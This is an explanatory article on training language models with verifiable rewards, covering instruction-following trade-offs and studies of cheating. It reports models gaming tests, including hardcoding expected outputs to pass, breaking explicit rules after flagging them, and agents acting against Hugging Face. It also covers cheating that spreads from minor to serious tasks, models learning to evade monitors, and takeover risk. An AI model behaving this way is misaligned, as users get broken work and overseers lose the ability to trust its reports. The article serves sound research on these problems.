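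Clay and colleagues argue that a more detailed reward can improve a model more than a reward for the final answer alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME 2025 problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Before training, the model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward for only the final answer raised this to 10.2%. When a language-model judge also gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the success rate reached 92.2%.

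This experiment is better evidence that partial credit speeds up learning than that it creates abilities the model lacked, though the researchers present it as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a pass@128 of 99.4%, meaning a 99.4% chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts, so it could already solve the problem by the measure that started the dispute. The researchers also had to know the solution to choose the five intermediate results. When they first trained a copy of the model to avoid the right answer, bringing its success rate to zero, the detailed reward helped it recover some of the steps but not the answer.

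### Are models still bounded by human demonstrators?

The demonstration limit applies to models that imitate people, while the pass@k dispute concerns a different limit, the range of the base model. A base model was trained on the work of millions of people and can combine it in ways that none of them tried. So a model could stay within its base model's range and still produce something no person has demonstrated.

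Systems built on language models have found mathematical results that no person had demonstrated. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), a model writes programs and an automatic check scores their output. The system worked on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points of a grid as possible without any three forming a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points. The largest set known before had 496, so nobody could have written a demonstration of the new solution.

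AlphaEvolve, which the same company presented in 2025, works in a similar way. It found a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

These results don't show whether the ability came from pretraining or from rewards. The models had gone through more than one stage of training, and both systems searched on a large scale, keeping the best programs and asking the model to improve them. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a proof checker could identify it. A rare success is therefore useful in research mathematics even if the model can't repeat it. This gives developers a practical reason to care about pass@k at high k, and to avoid training that makes a model more reliable on familiar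 problems but stops it from occasionally solving hard ones.

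## Do models trained this way still follow instructions?

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both trained models to follow instructions. A verifier checks only the result, so a model can earn full reward while ignoring the rest of the request.

Suppose a user asks a model to repair a function that calculates shipping prices. The new version has to pass 12 tests and fit in 40 lines, and the user tells the model not to open the file with the expected prices. The tests and the line count are stated constraints that a program can check. The ban on opening the file limits how the model may reach its result. The user also wants the right price for every order, including the many that no test covers, but doesn't think to say so.

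A model could open the file, copy the 12 prices and write a function that returns them for the 12 tested orders. The function would pass every test and fit in 40 lines, but it would fail on any other order, and the model would have broken the user's rule to write it.

GRPO can make this shortcut more common. Suppose 14 of 16 attempts are honest repairs and the other 2 use the shortcut. Four of the honest repairs pass the tests, as do both shortcut attempts. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one gets −0.77. The shortcut therefore averages +1.29, while honest repairs average −0.18 because most of them fail.

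### Do reasoning models ignore stated constraints?

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added constraints to maths problems ranging from school exercises to AIME. Each of their 420 prompts had one to three constraints, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a set phrase. A program checked whether the model obeyed every constraint in the prompt.

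When 23 reasoning models were given maths problems with added constraints, the best at following the constraints, Qwen3-14B, did so on only 50.7% of the prompts. The constraints also made most models worse at the maths. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without constraints and 64.3% with them.

These scores alone can't show that reasoning training caused the failures, so the team also trained several Qwen2.5 models itself. For supervised fine-tuning, it used about 18,000 long solutions from another reasoning model, and for reinforcement learning it used GRPO with checked answers. These are the results for the general model with 7 billion parameters:

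| Training | Obeyed every constraint | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Imitating long solutions reduced instruction-following more than reinforcement learning did, and adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered compliance by only one more prompt. So the verifier isn't the only cause of the decline. Both methods trained the model only on maths, and neither trained it to keep following other instructions. For the three other models in the experiment, compliance fell by at most nine prompts out of 420, which is weak evidence of any effect.

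The starting models were also poor at following constraints, but developers usually give commercial models additional training. Such training helps explain why R1 scored far above R1-Zero on IFEval.

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Models followed instructions less often when their reasoning was longer, but harder problems also call for longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the correlation. Two experiments provide better evidence. In one, the team continued reinforcement learning on a small model distilled from R1, with different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model followed every constraint on 19.1% of prompts and averaged 28.7% on maths benchmarks. With a limit of about 8,000, it followed every constraint on 14.3% and averaged 39.8%.

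In the other experiment, the team repeated the constraints at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model could evidently follow many of the constraints it had broken before. But its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

### Do gains carry over to new constraints?

One remedy is to reward models for following instructions too, as Tülu 3 did with the 25 types of constraint in the IFEval benchmark. But a model trained on the same constraint types it is tested on might learn to follow those 25 and few others.

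*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced 58 new types of constraint for a test called IFBench and 29 others for training. One of the test constraints requires a response to contain two statements for every question. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval at the time, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

The researchers then applied GRPO to the DPO version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using the IFEval types and their own 29. These are the scores, in percent:

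| Model | IFEval (types used in training) | IFBench (unseen types) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO version after constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The training carried over to types of constraint the model hadn't seen, raising its score on them by 19 points, but the model still failed most of those prompts. A short program can check all the constraints, old and new, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model gets better at following an instruction like "keep the tone gentle".

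Variety in the training data helped. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. In one experiment, a model trained on number ranges that didn't overlap with the test's, such as a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences when the test asked for 1 to 20, did worse than one trained on a range that included the test's values. Part of what it learned was therefore tied to particular numbers.

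The verifier's signal also worked better in GRPO than in DPO. A model trained with DPO on preference pairs built from the same prompts and checks scored 79.7% on IFEval, compared with 89.7% for GRPO. On IFBench the difference was only about a point (29.3% against 30.6%).

### Obeying the constraint and missing the point

The chat score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, which suggests that the model had become worse at giving people what they wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 rate answers against the original request with the constraint removed. GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers higher before constraint training than after.

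In an extreme case, the trained model had to say how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The answer had to include at least 972 words, several highlighted sections and certain keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never addressed the flower shop. Tülu 3's developers had seen the same problem in the answer that consisted only of numbered paragraph labels.

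Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by bringing back a preference reward model. Let V be the reward from the constraint checks and S the preference score. The final reward F is:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

If V is 1, a list of keywords would now earn 0.5 and a good answer that obeys the constraints would earn 2. A good answer that breaks every constraint earns no bonus, so the model can't make up for ignoring the constraints by writing well.

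The chat score recovered to 31.6%. The paper describes the loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval, where the model scored 86.1%. On IFBench it scored only 30%, so it kept less than a quarter of the gain on unseen constraints. The runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of answers per prompt, so the preference score may not account for the whole loss. Even so, the results are a better argument for combining the two rewards than for expecting to do so without some loss.

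Training a model to reason doesn't have to make it worse at following instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models to reason before answering, with rewards for meeting constraints. The version built on Llama 3.1 scored 54.1% on IFBench, almost 10 points above the Tülu model, which has the same base but answered without this reasoning format. Pyatkin and colleagues credit reasoning for the better results on unseen constraints. But the reasoning models were also allowed answers five times as long and trained without a KL penalty, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Together with Fu and colleagues' results, this suggests that what the reward covers matters more than whether the model reasons. When the reward depends on meeting the constraints, a model can use its reasoning to plan how to meet them.

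A model can also score well on instruction following and still give answers that are of little use. The Qwen2.5 base model trained this way scored 53.7% on IFBench but only 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general answer quality. The second score was low because the model had no other post-training.

### How often do models break the rules to pass?

Evaluators can check some instructions, such as a ban on commas, by reading the model's answer. To check limits on the model's method, such as a ban on opening a certain file, they have to examine what it did while producing the answer.

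NIST, the US standards agency, says developers began to encounter reward hacking as they used reinforcement learning to train models for complex work such as software development. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes cheating by OpenAI's o3. METR first looked at runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run on the tasks where it had found cheating and found many more attempts, because much of the cheating had failed to produce a high score. A benchmark score alone therefore may not show how often a model tries to cheat.

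*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy. Hidden tests improved detection of cheating only minimally, while a language model judging the solutions was highly effective in clear cases.

In its cybersecurity tests, Britain's AI Security Institute counted as cheating any action that went outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited. It did not prompt any model to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Clearer instructions may not be enough when a model recognizes the user's limit and still breaks it.

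The best-known case happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI security evaluation. OpenAI had built the test environment to keep the agents off the internet. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents shared a communication channel and about 700 of them took part in actions against the AI platform Hugging Face.

Models differ enormously in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the range:

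| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

One of the strongest models has a cheating rate of only 0.8%, which suggests that training on checked results doesn't make cheating inevitable. Developers can apparently do a great deal to reduce it, though we can't tell from the tracker which of their methods worked. However, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if each is independent.

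The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so some cheating may happen because the user never stated the limits.

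### Does minor cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat on harmless tasks might also cheat on serious ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. The share of tasks on which it successfully cheated in ways that would cause serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In another experiment, they trained only on tasks without oversight, and successful cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%.

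All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the habit may have spread between them more easily than it would in real use. The researchers also trained with demonstrations instead of rewards. Their results show that cheating can spread once a model has learned it, and that a model can learn it by imitation as well as from a flawed verifier.

### Can people still read the reasoning?

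AISI's automated monitor looked for cheating in both the models' actions and their written reasoning. The reasoning is useful for this only if it is readable and related to what the model does, and rewarding the final answer doesn't guarantee either.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the first of these conditions. They define language drift as the distance between what people would write and what the model writes:

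LD(π) = E[D_KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))]

Here x is the problem, z is the reasoning, and y is the answer. P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would produce, π is the model, and the average is over problems.

They prove that supervised fine-tuning puts an upper limit on this distance, because the model has to match the reasoning in the demonstrations as well as the answers. RLVR sets no such limit when only the final answer earns a reward, because the model can then use any words in its reasoning as long as its answers don't get worse.

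The proof assumes that only the final answer is rewarded. It counts any sequence of models as a training run if the expected reward never falls, so it covers more than real training runs. It also leaves out the KL penalty, which developers use partly to keep a model's language fluent, as Clay and colleagues explain. Some developers drop the penalty, though, so this assumption is sometimes realistic.

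Sullivan and Koller also prove that a limit on drift always limits the best reward a model can reach. They take this as a sign that developers may have to choose between performance and readable reasoning. The theorem is weaker support for this than it seems, because drift includes differences in the answers as well as in the reasoning. If people get the baker's problem wrong 2% of the time, a model that is wrong once in a million attempts has a drift of at least 0.18, even if its reasoning is in perfect English. As the model's error rate approaches zero, this minimum grows without limit, but extremely slowly. At one error in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, it is only about 4.5.

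The researchers acknowledge that the answers alone can produce this effect and that they don't know how large the trade-off is in practice. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept to people's usual reasoning would have to give incorrect arguments for correct answers. But a model could also find a correct argument that few people would think of and write it in plain English.

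Their experiments tested the narrower claim that drift appears when a task is new to the model. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using either supervised fine-tuning or RLVR. They then gave three other small models part of the reasoning, without the problem, and had them predict which answer it would lead to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. One Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

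Qwen showed almost no difference. It could already answer about 61% of the problems, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so it had less to learn. This fits the hypothesis, but three small models and one dataset are weak evidence, and the researchers did not test the trade-off between readability and reward.

Other experiments give mixed results on that trade-off. In DeepSeek's test, the reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced coding performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a small model with only an accuracy reward destroyed its language consistency, and adding another reward restored it without reducing accuracy. Asking for readable reasoning in the prompt is less reliable. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open reasoning models on instructions about the reasoning itself, such as its language, format or length, and even the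 best model followed them less than 25% of the time.

Readable reasoning can also fail to match the answer. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) examined a model that names an object in its reasoning and then draws a box around it in a picture. The reward depended only on the box. After 500 training steps, the model drew the right box but named the wrong object in 4.98% of 10,000 cases, up from 4.01%. The increase is small, but a monitor that read only the reasoning would have been wrong about what the model did in all of these mismatched cases.

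*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning influenced its answer and whether an outside reader could reach the same answer from that reasoning. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Supervised fine-tuning before RLVR helped, which is another reason to keep demonstrations in post-training.

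### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF and an OpenAI Foundation board member, thinks training for high scores could end in disaster. He said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and people could not stop them.

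According to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Gray Swan measures this kind of behaviour. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A capable enough model might then treat its restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles to a high score. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident unfolded much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

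There is much stronger evidence that models exploit checks, and that some break explicit rules to do so, than that this behavior will grow into an attempt to take control. Whether it does depends on what future models can do and how much freedom people give them, and these benchmarks measure neither. Christiano has no mathematical model behind the warning and calls any figure a subjective opinion, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

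Verifiable rewards may also be safer than the learned ones they partly replaced. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* argues that an exact check can't drift or reward flattery, and that people can audit its code line by line. A developer can often find and close a gap in a check, whereas a reward model's mistakes are spread across millions of parameters. In the shipping example, the developer could block access to the price file and test many more orders.

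This works best for short tasks with a clear result. The checks that rewarded a page of bold keywords worked as coded, but they failed because nobody had included the question about the flower shop. A task that takes an agent hours leaves room for many more such omissions, and nobody can list them all in advance.

Gray Swan's low cheating rates are the best available evidence that developers can train models heavily on results without teaching most of them to cheat. But a model that had learned to hide its cheating could also have a low rate if the tests didn't detect it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training under a monitor may inadvertently teach models to evade the monitor.
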